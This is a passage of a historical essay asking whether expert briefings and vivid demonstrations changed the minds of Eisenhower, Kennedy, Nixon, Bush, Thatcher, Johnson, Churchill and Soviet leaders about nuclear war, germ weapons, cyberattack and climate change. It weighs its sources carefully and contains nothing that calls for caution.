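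Nikita Khrushchev became head of the Soviet Communist Party in September 1953. The Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal later quoted him as saying that when he took the post and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. He said he slept again only after he became convinced that nobody could ever use them, but that the Soviet Union still had to be prepared.

This account is weak evidence for a change of mind in 1953. Khrushchev made the remark years afterwards, and Heikal, who published it in 1978, names no briefer and gives no figures. The remark also made Khrushchev sound humane and sensible to a foreign visitor. His public conduct is better documented, and for some time it suggested that he had not changed his mind. In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet prime minister, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Khrushchev and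 his allies attacked this as defeatism, and Malenkov was soon saying that war would destroy only capitalism. The quarrel was partly a struggle for power, so Khrushchev may have privately agreed with Malenkov but found it useful to condemn him.

In February 1956, after Malenkov had lost his post, Khrushchev told a party congress that war between the two systems was no longer inevitable. Yet when Britain and France invaded Egypt that November, he wrote to the British prime minister asking what would happen if a stronger state attacked Britain with modern destructive weapons. Britain was already calling off the invasion, but Burr and Kimball report that Khrushchev came away convinced that nuclear threats worked. If Heikal quoted him accurately, the speech and the threat are consistent, because a leader who is sure that nobody will use nuclear weapons may feel safer making threats with them.

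### Kennedy's briefings in 1961

John F. Kennedy heard his first Net Evaluation briefing on 20 July 1961, while the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey and his staff described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the scenario's assumptions. Hickey's group estimated the deaths and concluded that the framework of the federal government and many state governments would be "shattered".

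The best-known line associated with the briefing is Kennedy's remark to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." Rusk reported it in his 1990 memoir. The National Security Archive says only that Kennedy may have made the remark after this briefing. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had told the story in *Danger and Survival* in 1988 and placed it in the summer of 1961. But Bundy described the remark as something Kennedy said to Rusk, so he may well have heard the story from Rusk. Another aide, Roswell Gilpatric, remembered that Kennedy walked out in the middle of the presentation and never had another. Gilpatric was certainly wrong that Kennedy never had another, because Kennedy attended briefings by the same group in 1962 and 1963.

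Colonel Howard Burris, military aide to Vice President Lyndon Johnson, made a short note at the time that doesn't mention anyone being horrified. He recorded that Kennedy asked how much damage a pre-emptive American attack would do, what would happen if war came in the winter of 1962, and how long people would have to stay in shelters, which was about two weeks. The American Prospect published the note in 1994 and took it as evidence that the military was planning a nuclear first strike for 1963. The National Security Archive rejects this, because the subcommittee was analysing a Soviet attack and other officials wrote the war plans. Kennedy told everyone to keep the meeting secret, but that may have had more to do with the size of the audience than with horror. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*, 44 people attended, and after leaks to the press only 11 came the following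 year.

Five days after the briefing, Kennedy asked Congress for about $3.2 billion more for defence and $207 million for fallout shelters. His question about shelters suggests a link, but he had already called for a larger shelter programme in May, and the Berlin crisis explains most of the rest of the request. He had also said in his January inaugural address that humanity could now end all human life. The July briefing probably made a danger he already accepted feel more real, but there is no good evidence that it changed his estimate of that danger.

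On 13 September Lemnitzer briefed Kennedy on the SIOP. If the United States used its full force, it would send more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against over 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe. Lemnitzer told him that the military had designed the plan to work as a whole and that carrying out only part of it would involve grave risks, which meant a president could destroy China in a war it had not joined.

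Earlier that month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had proposed a much smaller first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. According to Jensen, Kaysen estimated that this would kill between half a million and a million people in the Soviet Union, and that any Soviet reply against American cities might kill five to ten million. A week after the SIOP briefing, Kennedy met Lemnitzer and the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. He had sent them questions beforehand about whether a surprise attack could succeed. Five days after the meeting, he told the United Nations that mankind must put an end to war, or war would put an end to mankind. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then had the planners rewrite the SIOP so that a president could hold back some of the attacks. Kennedy responded to a frightening plan mainly by looking for more usable versions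 of it, as Levy's distinction between new means and new goals would lead us to expect.

A much less famous briefing provides better evidence that Kennedy changed his mind. In 1962, the subcommittee had concluded that "the net balance" after a nuclear war would favour the United States. On 12 September 1963, its new director, General Leon Johnson, told Kennedy that neither side could now avoid very severe damage, even by striking first. According to the record of the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that a pre-emptive attack no longer offered an advantage.

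Even in this case, it is hard to tell how much the briefing changed leaders' views. Bundy had given Kennedy the conclusions and some suggested questions beforehand, and Kennedy had been through the Cuban missile crisis since the previous report. In December 1962 he was already saying that anyone who resorted to nuclear weapons moved "into a whole new world", according to the National Security Archive's *Cold War U.S. Commanders-in-Chief Repeatedly Expressed Aversion to Going Nuclear*. McNamara had heard much the same analysis in his first week in office. On 26 January 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, analysts told him that attacking Soviet forces, even first, could not reliably prevent unacceptable damage. The 1963 briefing also cannot explain why the United States signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests, because it had done so five weeks earlier.

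### Why the arsenals kept growing

The United States had 720 atomic bombs in Truman's last year in office, according to Burr. Figures the government later declassified show a stockpile of about 18,600 weapons at the end of 1960 and about 28,000 at the end of 1963. Most of the stockpile's growth happened under Eisenhower and Kennedy, the two presidents who heard the worst estimates.

The simplest explanation is that they thought the weapons prevented war. Eisenhower's strategy was to make a major war so dreadful that no Soviet leader would risk starting one. If that is right, a briefing on 50 million deaths is a reason to keep the weapons, because Soviet leaders can estimate the deaths too. This is hard to refute because the war did not happen. But it explains why Eisenhower kept a large arsenal better than it explains why the arsenal kept growing. In November 1958, he thought the planned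 attack was about as destructive as it should be. The stockpile then held about 7,300 weapons, and it more than doubled in the next two years.

Much of that growth came from how the military calculated its needs. Planners listed targets, decided how certain they wanted to be of destroying each one, and assigned enough weapons to reach that level. For the SIOP, they usually wanted at least a 90 percent chance of achieving the intended damage. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance, one is not enough and two give 91 percent, so the requirement doubles. Any general who finds another target, or expects more bombers to be shot down, will ask for still more weapons. Kistiakowsky and some navy and army leaders thought the results were excessive, but the 90 percent standard remained in place.

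Secrecy made these calculations hard to challenge. Burr writes that Gerard Smith, a State Department official, realised in the mid-1950s that his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not understand how many people an American attack would kill. Smith could not correct him immediately because others in the room lacked the right clearance. The planners worked at a base in Nebraska, and civilians did not thoroughly review the SIOP until after the Cold War. Presidents asked for more limited options, but the planners often did not follow their guidance. This was still a problem when Ronald Reagan received his SIOP briefing.

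The people who briefed presidents also proposed most of the remedies. In 1957, after describing a ruined country, the subcommittee recommended better air defences, missile defences, forces on constant alert, protected missile sites and fallout shelters, and it repeated such advice in later years. Some of these measures were reasonable because they would have made a surprise attack less tempting. But a president who accepted the warning and asked what to do would hear mainly about things to build. This fits the prediction that leaders respond more readily when someone offers a workable plan, but it also shows that the plan may increase the number of weapons that frightened them.

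Neither Eisenhower nor his advisers could see a safe way to pursue arms control, the obvious alternative. In a letter described by the Eisenhower Foundation, he argued that total disarmament would need strict inspections, which he believed the Soviet Union would never accept. He also argued that nuclear weapons favoured whichever side was willing to attack by surprise. Truman had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. Jensen quotes him as saying that nobody wanted to use it, but that the United States had to have it "if only for bargaining power with the Soviets". Realists such as Mearsheimer would expect any leader with an armed rival to reason this way, whatever the leader had learned about casualties.

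Nuclear weapons were also cheap compared with the armies they replaced. Eisenhower worried that military spending would damage the economy and lead to government controls over American life. In a 1958 letter to Dulles, he put "the costs of relative security" among the greatest difficulties facing the world. These worries made him depend more on the bomb, because he could not otherwise cut spending on soldiers.

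Kennedy also had a political problem, because he had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which turned out to be false. McNamara did not accept that a small force of missile submarines would be enough to deter an attack, and the administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara admitted to Kennedy that fewer would do, but said that 1,000 was the smallest number they could take to Congress without being murdered. This is an insider's anecdote and its exact wording is unreliable, but it is consistent with pressure from the air force, which wanted several times as many missiles.

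Deterrence and the planners' methods together seem to explain most of the arsenal's size. Deterrence gave both presidents a reason to keep a large arsenal, and the planners turned that aim into thousands of specific weapons. A president who wanted fewer would have had to overrule the military on technical questions every year. Refusing to use a weapon in a crisis took only one order, and the presidents' fears are easiest to see in those decisions. Eisenhower insisted in 1958 that conventional weapons be used first, and Jensen reports that he rejected several staff proposals for limited nuclear use.

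Eisenhower gave up some of his control even over the use of nuclear weapons, though. On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, he and his aide Andrew Goodpaster showed the president-elect a book of instructions that gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. Eisenhower feared nuclear war, but he had approved these arrangements because he also feared that a surprise attack might destroy the United States before a president could order a response.

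The presidents later lost one source of bad news. In late 1964, in a briefing on a possible crisis in Europe, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee suggested to McNamara that defending the continent without nuclear weapons would be harder and more expensive than he had claimed. James Goodby, who worked on the report, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry". The next day McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, arguing that other offices were doing the same work better, and President Johnson agreed.

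## Briefings on germ weapons, cyberattack and climate change

Eisenhower and Kennedy learned how many people a nuclear war would kill and kept their weapons, partly because the Soviet Union had them too. Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The records suggest that he did so without becoming more afraid of the weapons, although his decision looks like better evidence of a change of mind than anything Eisenhower or Kennedy did.

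### Nixon and biological weapons

Nixon left little record of any view about germ weapons before 1969. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme he inherited had come to fruition after 25 years of effort.

The most persistent critic of the programme was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview given at 94, he recalls visiting the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963 as a government consultant. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, and the United States would lose one of its main advantages if a cheap weapon could kill as many people.

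Meselson wrote papers on the subject, but McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy to take it up. Nixon's adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a friend who had worked in the building next to Meselson's at Harvard. Meselson says they met by chance at Boston airport after Kissinger's appointment, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson's memory of these years is imperfect, since he says in the same interview that Ronald Reagan proposed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed. But the Nixon Library's *November 25, 1969* lists a telephone call between Kissinger and Meselson on the evening Nixon announced his decision, which supports the claim that the two were in close touch.

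The formal review began when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review in the spring of 1969 and Kissinger then recommended one to Nixon, according to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Laird's own department was slow to contribute, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Laird also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped together chemical warfare and biological research. Separating them would make it easier to give up one and keep the other. Nixon's defence secretary had asked for the review, whereas Eisenhower and Kennedy had faced a military that wanted more weapons.

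Meselson explained the military side of his argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Germs take days to kill people, he said, so if an enemy sprayed anthrax over American cities, the United States would have time to fire all its missiles, which the germs could not damage. Senator Stuart Symington objected that the victims might not know who had attacked them. Meselson replied that the attacker could not rely on this, and would face the whole American nuclear force if the Americans guessed correctly. He accepted that smaller attacks were more realistic. But he thought germ weapons were useless in a major conflict between nuclear powers, and that they offered real advantages to small or poor countries without nuclear weapons.

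If that is right, the United States would gain little from having germ weapons and lose a lot if other countries copied them. The argument also depends on American restraint making copying less likely, which was harder to establish. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning the weapons while secretly expanding its own programme.

The National Security Council met on 18 November to consider a 51-page report from the review. According to the Office of the Historian, the meeting was mainly about chemical weapons, with some discussion of tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Germ weapons seem to have been the easier question. A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce them and limit its research to defensive measures such as immunisation. In his written statement, preserved in the Meselson CBW Archive, he warned of "global epidemics"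 and harm to future generations.

In private, Nixon sounded less fearful of the weapons than that language suggests. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president called that evening about publicity. Nixon wanted Kissinger to tell the staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this or several other recent successes, and he thought it would give the liberals in the White House something to think about. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Safire's account is retrospective, but it fits Meselson's argument that a nuclear power did not need germ weapons.

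Meselson also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. He says Kissinger passed it to Nixon and told him that it made a big impression. The Meselson CBW Archive lists a letter of 23 June 1969 in which Kissinger thanks him for the book. The letter confirms that Kissinger received the book, but not that Nixon read it. The review was already under way by then.

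A smaller decision three months later best shows how Nixon judged such questions. His officials disagreed about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, the State Department wanted to renounce them, and Kissinger recommended renouncing only those made by living organisms. Nixon renounced them all. Meselson had written a paper on toxins, full of technical material about artillery shells and absorption through the skin. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that the only part that had mattered to the president was a section he had added on the president's authority and credibility. It quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism.

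The policy lasted, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* ordered an annual review of the remaining research. When Nixon announced the decision, he also backed a British draft treaty, noting that only Canada had supported it until then. The draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972. But Nixon does not seem to have cared much about it. According to the historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, he called it a "silly biological warfare thing" on a White House tape from that month.

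Nixon probably did not change his estimate of how likely or how deadly a germ attack would be. He concluded, or let others conclude for him, that the weapons were worth less to the United States than the credit he would get for giving them up. This was still a major success for Meselson, who had looked for an argument that would persuade a president who was not frightened.

### Bush, McConnell and the banks

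George W. Bush had some reason to know about cyberattacks before 2007. His administration had published a national strategy on the subject in 2003. Washingtonian's *Hacking the Bad Guys* reports that before invading Iraq that year, military planners dropped a plan to attack Saddam Hussein's banking system with a virus because they feared it would spread to banks elsewhere. The article also has the best-known account of how Bush became alarmed.

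Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, asked for an hour in the Oval Office to propose hacking the phones and computers that Iraqi insurgents used to plan roadside bombings. Bush agreed within 15 minutes. McConnell used the remaining time to tell him that enemies could hack American banks and power grids in similar ways. He said that if the 11 September attackers had successfully struck a single American bank through its computers, the economic damage would have been ten times as great. Bush looked incredulous and asked whether someone could hack the secure phone on his desk. He then asked Henry Paulson, his Treasury secretary and a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, whether McConnell was right. Paulson said he was, and that his own worst fear at Goldman had been a hacker corrupting a major bank's data. Bush gave McConnell 30 days to write a plan.

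Bush could not judge McConnell's warning himself, so asking Paulson was a sensible way to check it. McConnell had run the intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, and cyberdefence was his pet project. Suppose Bush put the chance of a ruinous attack on the banks at 2 percent and, because of McConnell's enthusiasm, gave his warning a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The warning alone would have raised Bush's estimate to about 3 percent. If he then gave Paulson's answer a ratio of 5, the two ratios would multiply to 7.5 and his estimate would rise to about 13 percent.

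Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two men reached their views independently. McConnell's team at Booz Allen had written a report with New York Stock Exchange officials about how hackers could alter banks' records. Paulson was a leading figure on Wall Street, so he may have picked up his fear from the same people. In that case, his answer should have influenced Bush less than it apparently did.

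The date of the meeting is also a problem. A National Journal article quoted in emptywheel's *The Cyber-Surge* says that Bush authorised the operation in Iraq at an Oval Office meeting in May 2007. But Melissa Hathaway, who led the cybersecurity effort under McConnell, writes in *Integrating the IC's Cyber Security Mission* (2024) that intelligence officials had already briefed Bush at the National Security Agency in March 2007. She writes that at the end he asked what other countries could do to the United States. He then told McConnell to organise a full assessment, and on 1 April McConnell ordered 20 agencies to send senior staff to a study group.

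If both dates are right, the famous scene in May cannot have started the effort. Bush may have learned about foreign hacking in March and about the banks in May. People who were there may also have turned one conversation into two, because in both accounts Bush hears what America can do to others before the talk turns to its own vulnerability. Hathaway's account is not neutral either, since she had led the programme, and she wrote it 17 years later. But she is less likely to have misremembered an administrative fact, such as the study group's start in April, than who said what in a meeting.

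The plan took longer than 30 days. In June the study group told the heads of the intelligence agencies that hackers had attacked more than 200 companies and suppliers in the defence industry. Hathaway says the agency heads reacted as if they were hearing about the threat for the first time. The group briefed Bush and his cabinet on 20 September. Bush accepted its recommendations and told his budget director to find new money, so that the agencies would not have to take it from existing programmes. In January 2008 he signed a directive that created the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, one of the largest intelligence programmes of his presidency.

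This is fairly good evidence that Bush meant what he said. The programme was mostly secret and he was in his last year in office, so he could not expect to win many votes with it. Yet it did little about the danger that had alarmed him in the Oval Office. The Washingtonian article describes a plan to reduce the number of connections between government networks and the internet from thousands to fewer than a hundred, and to have the National Security Agency watch over military and intelligence networks. The banks were still mostly responsible for their own defences. Protecting them would have meant regulating private companies, which was much harder for a Republican president to do.

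Bush continued to receive quarterly reports on the initiative. In November 2008 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also briefed him on a serious attack on Pentagon computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. Barack Obama kept the initiative and gradually widened it to cover power, finance and other essential services. He had his own reasons for concern, since hackers had broken into his campaign's files in 2008. The task force that ran Bush's programme lasted until 2015, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replaced it with a centre that Hathaway considers much weaker.

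### Thatcher and the greenhouse effect

Margaret Thatcher was not an early believer in climate change, even though she had studied chemistry at Oxford and worked as a research chemist before entering politics. The historian Jon Agar reports that when the government's chief scientist, John Ashworth, tried to brief her on the subject soon after she became prime minister in 1979, she asked whether he wanted her to worry about the weather. The story comes from Ashworth's later recollection, but he had little to gain from describing a failed briefing.

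Crispin Tickell, a diplomat who had written a book on climate in the 1970s, had more success. *Thatcher first to tackle climate change* (Darwall, 2013) describes a flight home from Paris in May 1984 on which Thatcher asked her officials for new ideas for the G7 summit in London. Tickell suggested climate change. Unlike Ashworth, he was responding to a request from her. He later became Britain's ambassador to the United Nations and continued to advise her informally.

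In September 1988 Thatcher said in her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* that it was possible that humanity had "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She listed the rise in greenhouse gases, the hole in the ozone layer and acid rain, and noted that the five warmest years in a century of records had all been in the 1980s. The danger of rising seas had been "brought home" to her, she said, at a Commonwealth conference in 1987, when the president of the Maldives told her that the highest point in his country was six feet above sea level. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely most on this kind of personal, concrete evidence.

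The speech was more cautious than its reputation. Thatcher said that greenhouse gases had "led some to fear" a global heat trap, and she asked for research to establish cause and effect. This suggests that she thought the danger serious enough to investigate, and perhaps to plan for, but not that she was sure of it. She had become more confident by May 1990, when she opened a new climate research centre. In her speech there, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she praised a report by some 300 scientists as an "authoritative early warning system".

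She also had political reasons to take up the subject. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* describes her as consciously looking for new issues that voters would care about once the economy no longer dominated politics. She had defeated the coal miners' union in 1985 and supported nuclear power, so warnings about burning coal troubled her less than they would have troubled a Labour leader. But concern about the environment put her at odds with many on the right, and it brought little publicity at first. Her staff expected television crews to light the speech, but none came, and she had to read it by candlelight.

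An early draft included a world levy on fuel prices, which would have given people a reason to burn less. Nigel Lawson, the chancellor of the exchequer, had the line removed, and his officials called such ideas "political dynamite". Thatcher's private office asked the speechwriter whether she was strongly attached to the proposal or he was only fleshing out some loose ideas from a weekend discussion. It is therefore unclear from the files whether she gave up something she wanted. She did accept some possible cost later, in 1990, when she offered to return Britain's carbon dioxide emissions to that year's level by 2005 if other countries did their share.

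Her alarm did not last. In *Statecraft* (2002), she mocked "doomsters", questioned how much of the warming people had caused, and called climate change a marvellous excuse for worldwide socialism. Writers who doubt climate science have emphasized this change. A column quoted in Hot Air's *Margaret Thatcher, the first climate-change skeptic* (2010) says that in 1988 she had "fallen under the spell" of Tickell, and presents the later book as a dramatic twist.

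A change in the proposed remedy explains her retreat better than new evidence does, because the scientific case had become stronger since 1990. In 1988 she could call for research and good stewardship. By 2002 dealing with climate change meant the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding limits on emissions, and its supporters included many politicians she distrusted. If she thought they were exaggerating the danger to justify more government, she would give their warnings less weight, just as the leader who suspects a scientist of wanting funding does. The people around her had also changed, and now included advisers more hostile to environmental regulation. Tickell seems to have changed her mind for some years, but perhaps only while worrying about the climate was compatible with her other beliefs.

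### The slides for Boris Johnson

Boris Johnson publicly rejected parts of climate science for years before he became prime minister in July 2019. In a 2013 newspaper column he wrote that he had an open mind about whether the Earth was heading for a small ice age. In December 2015, after world leaders met in Paris to agree on limiting warming, he wrote that fear of man-made warming was "without foundation" as far as he understood the science. These columns recorded his position at the time, and we have no such record for Nixon or Bush. But he was a journalist writing to entertain conservative readers, so the columns may exaggerate his private doubts.

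In 2021 he told reporters that he had been on a "road to Damascus", and that a briefing soon after he took office had been "a very important moment". He said that government scientists had gone through the evidence with him, and that the "almost vertical kink upward" in the temperature graph was very hard to dispute. For *Revealed*, Carbon Brief later obtained the slides and 38 emails about the briefing through a freedom of information request. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, led the briefing in the Cabinet Room on 28 January 2020, and Stephen Belcher, chief scientist at the Met Office, the national weather service, presented the slides.

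There were 11 slides, and Belcher called them "reasonably vanilla". The first had graphs of carbon dioxide, global temperature and sea level, and a map of recent warming. The second compared measured temperatures with computer simulations. Simulations that included human influence matched the measurements closely, while those that left it out diverged from them after about 1960. This comparison bears most directly on what Johnson had disputed, because it concerns the cause of warming and not just its existence. The next slides covered the loss of Arctic sea ice, extreme heat and rainfall, and harm from floods, fires and disease. The rest were mostly about the future, with projections of temperature and of sea level around Britain, the effect of countries' current promises, and a table of possible tipping points, beyond which part of the climate system might shift into a new state.

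The slides contained nothing new or secret. Carbon Brief's editor, Leo Hickman, told The Independent in *Slide show which convinced Johnson climate crisis is real in 2019* that most of them were "101 climate science". (The briefing was in 2020, despite the headline.) One slide's title called the decline of Arctic sea ice a tipping point, and a scientist pointed out before the meeting that it isn't strictly one.

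The emails show that Johnson's advisers were sceptical and had thought about what would persuade them. The invitation went out on behalf of Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, as part of a series of "teach-ins". The prime minister's office asked why climate targets used round numbers like 2050 and 1.5 degrees. It also asked whether the people who wrote the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, were scientists at all, and whether the reports deserved attention. An official asked whether they should worry that estimates of how much the planet would warm had stayed so uncertain for so long.

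The organisers chose speakers with this audience in mind. They invited Richard Barker of the National Physical Laboratory, an expert on measurement who could talk about uncertainty. Belcher suggested mentioning Berkeley Earth, an American group from outside the field that had independently checked the temperature records. He noted that one possible speaker was "quite campaigning", and that a colleague had thought another might "appear too close". The officials evidently believed Johnson's team would discount a warning from anyone who looked like an activist.

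None of the released emails describes how Johnson reacted on the day. An ally later told The Sunday Times that the briefing had a "huge impact", but that was in 2021, when Britain was about to host COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. A story of conversion was useful then because it let Johnson admit to his old columns while urging other countries to change their minds too. He had also received at least one more briefing by then, in March 2021, on what 2 and 4 degrees of warming would do, and his memory may have combined the two.

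The best-known evidence against the conversion story comes from Claire O'Neill, a former energy minister whom Johnson had appointed to run COP26. His government dismissed her on 31 January 2020, three days after the briefing. On 4 February she told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that he had admitted to her that he "doesn't really get it". Her remark is limited evidence against the story, because she had just lost her job and did not say when he had admitted this, so it could have been before he saw the slides. It may even support his account, because it suggests that he did not privately accept the science until after he became prime minister.

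A more serious problem is that Johnson had publicly supported cutting emissions before the briefing. In June 2019, under his predecessor, Theresa May, Parliament wrote a target of net zero by 2050 into law. In his first statement to the House of Commons as prime minister that July, Johnson looked forward to a Britain that would no longer contribute to the destruction of the planet through carbon emissions. Britain agreed in September to host COP26, and his party's manifesto in December promised to meet the 2050 target. On the day O'Neill gave her interview, Johnson launched the conference and brought forward a planned ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2040 to 2035. The government could hardly have prepared that policy in the week after the briefing.

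So the briefing did not cause Britain's commitment to net zero, and it came too late to explain why Johnson began to talk about climate change. It could still have changed what he believed. A politician can support a popular target without thinking much about the science, and then learn that the evidence is stronger than he had supposed. Johnson later went beyond the commitment he had inherited by pledging, in April 2021, to cut emissions by 78 percent from their 1990 level by 2035. In 2023, after leaving office, he criticised Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, for delaying the ban on petrol cars, when much of their party was turning against such measures. The criticism did him little harm, but Thatcher did less to defend climate policy after she left office.

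Johnson probably moved from loosely held doubt to acceptance between 2015 and 2021, and the slides probably helped, but we have only his word that they were the main cause. Carla Denyer, co-leader of the Green Party, told The Independent that he had instead realised how strongly the public favoured action. Both explanations could be true, since people accept evidence more easily when they have no reason to resist its conclusion.

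### What the successful briefings shared

In three of these cases, much the same message had failed to move a leader before. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons did not persuade Bundy in 1963. McConnell was among the experts who warned Bill Clinton's administration about computer networks in the 1990s, when he ran the National Security Agency. Clinton signed a directive in 1998, but according to Washingtonian he was reluctant to do anything that might hold back business on the internet. Thatcher dismissed Ashworth's warning before accepting Tickell's. Comparing each success with the earlier failure gives some idea of why the later attempt worked, although the evidence for climate change and cyberattack also grew stronger in the meantime.

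Access partly explains why these briefings worked. Meselson never met Nixon, but he knew Nixon's gatekeeper. McConnell had become Bush's chief intelligence adviser, and Tickell was on the plane with Thatcher. The office of Johnson's gatekeeper arranged his briefing and set its questions. It probably also helped that these leaders or their advisers had asked for information, though not always about the danger itself. Bohr and Oppenheimer, by contrast, had to press for meetings about a subject that Churchill and Truman did not want to discuss.

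The briefers also had help from people with less reason to exaggerate. Paulson vouched for McConnell, and Belcher could point to independent checks on the temperature record. This supports the prediction that source credibility matters. Nixon is an exception, since he does not seem to have doubted or checked anything about germ weapons, perhaps because he did not need to decide how dangerous they were.

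The most consistent feature of these cases is that the remedy required little sacrifice. The United States could give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. Bush could protect government networks without regulating the banks, Thatcher could call for research, and Johnson inherited a target that most of Parliament supported. Nobody asked these leaders to sacrifice nearly as much as nuclear disarmament would have required of Eisenhower. Thatcher's belief seems to have weakened when the remedy required more sacrifice.

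The cases give less support to the idea that leaders need a vivid experience. Bush responded to a comparison with 11 September, which he had lived through, and Thatcher remembered the president of the Maldives. But Johnson said a temperature graph had persuaded him, and the passage that reportedly settled Nixon's decision on toxins was about his own credibility.

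## Demonstrations, exercises, films and novels

Yarhi-Milo's work suggests that leaders respond more to what they can see and feel. If so, a weapons test, an exercise, a film or a novel should change more minds than a briefing, which consists mostly of words and numbers. Several famous stories offer only limited support for this, because in most of them the leader never saw the demonstration, was already worried, or had officials check whether the film or novel was realistic.

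### The hydrogen bomb in March 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, code-named Castle Bravo. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* says that the weapons in this test series, one of which reached 15 megatons, seem to have surprised even their designers with their power. Bravo's fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, American officials tried to control what the public learned, but the story came out after the boat returned to port in mid-March.

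A newspaper alarmed Winston Churchill about the hydrogen bomb slightly before the news of Bravo's fallout. He had dismissed Bohr's concerns about the atomic bomb in 1944. In August 1945 he was eager for a share of the credit for the bomb, and told the House of Commons that he and Truman had decided to use it, according to the International Churchill Society (2020).

On 17 February Sterling Cole, the congressman who chaired the committee on atomic energy, gave a speech in Chicago about a 1952 hydrogen explosion that had left a hole 175 feet deep in the ocean bed. Churchill wrote in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower* that he had read the speech and discussed it with his expert advisers, who told him the explosion might have pulverised the ground three or four times as deep. That would make it impossible to protect anyone except small groups of staff. Four or five of the latest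 bombs would kill several million people. He also feared that an enemy could explode a bomb in the sea upwind of Britain and let the radioactive cloud drift over the country. The letter had reached Washington by 12 March, before the fishing boat was back in port.

Churchill was surprised that Cole's speech had attracted so little comment. He thought that horror at such facts drove most people into a "merciful numbness", which the few men with supreme responsibility could not allow themselves. This resembles Slovic's psychic numbing, although Slovic attributes the numbness to the size of the numbers. Churchill told Eisenhower to imagine "what my thoughts are about London", which suggests that he made the danger vivid for himself by picturing it in a place he knew.

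The letter is strong evidence that Churchill's views changed, because he wrote it privately within weeks of reading the speech, and his earlier views are on record. He also wrote it before Bravo became a political issue in Britain. By 26 March, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Tests of H-Bombs*, members of Parliament were preparing to ask him to seek a delay in further tests, so his later statements could reflect pressure from them.

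His fear had less effect on policy. In the letter he asked again for a meeting between the American, British and Soviet leaders, but he had wanted one since at least the spring of 1953. Like Truman, he found the hydrogen bomb appalling but still wanted his country to have it. In the summer of 1954 a sub-committee of his Cabinet decided that Britain would build one, and he wrote to the Queen about the decision on 16 July, in a letter listed in HistoryLab's *The H Bomb* (1954).

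The Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, gave his warning about the end of civilisation in a speech on 12 March. Time's *The Cold War* observed that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that a new war would destroy only capitalism. It is not clear what prompted him. Bravo's fallout was not yet public, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb containing thermonuclear fuel the previous August, so he may have had frightening reports of his own. He also had a political motive, because he wanted to spend more on consumer goods and less on the heavy industry that supplied the armed forces, which was easier to justify if nobody could win the next war.

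Malenkov reversed himself within weeks. Time reported that he told one chamber of the Soviet parliament that an aggressor who used atomic weapons would be crushed, while Khrushchev told the other that such a war would end in the collapse of capitalism. Malenkov's colleagues brought up his original remark in January 1955, when they were removing him from office. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) records Khrushchev's complaint that comrades had taken the remark for party policy. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called it a very dangerous theoretical error and accused the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie of writing the same "gibberish". By Molotov's account, Malenkov's only defence was that he had overlooked it. A party document of 8 February, the day Malenkov resigned, called his statement "theoretically mistaken and politically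 harmful" (Wilson Center, 1955).

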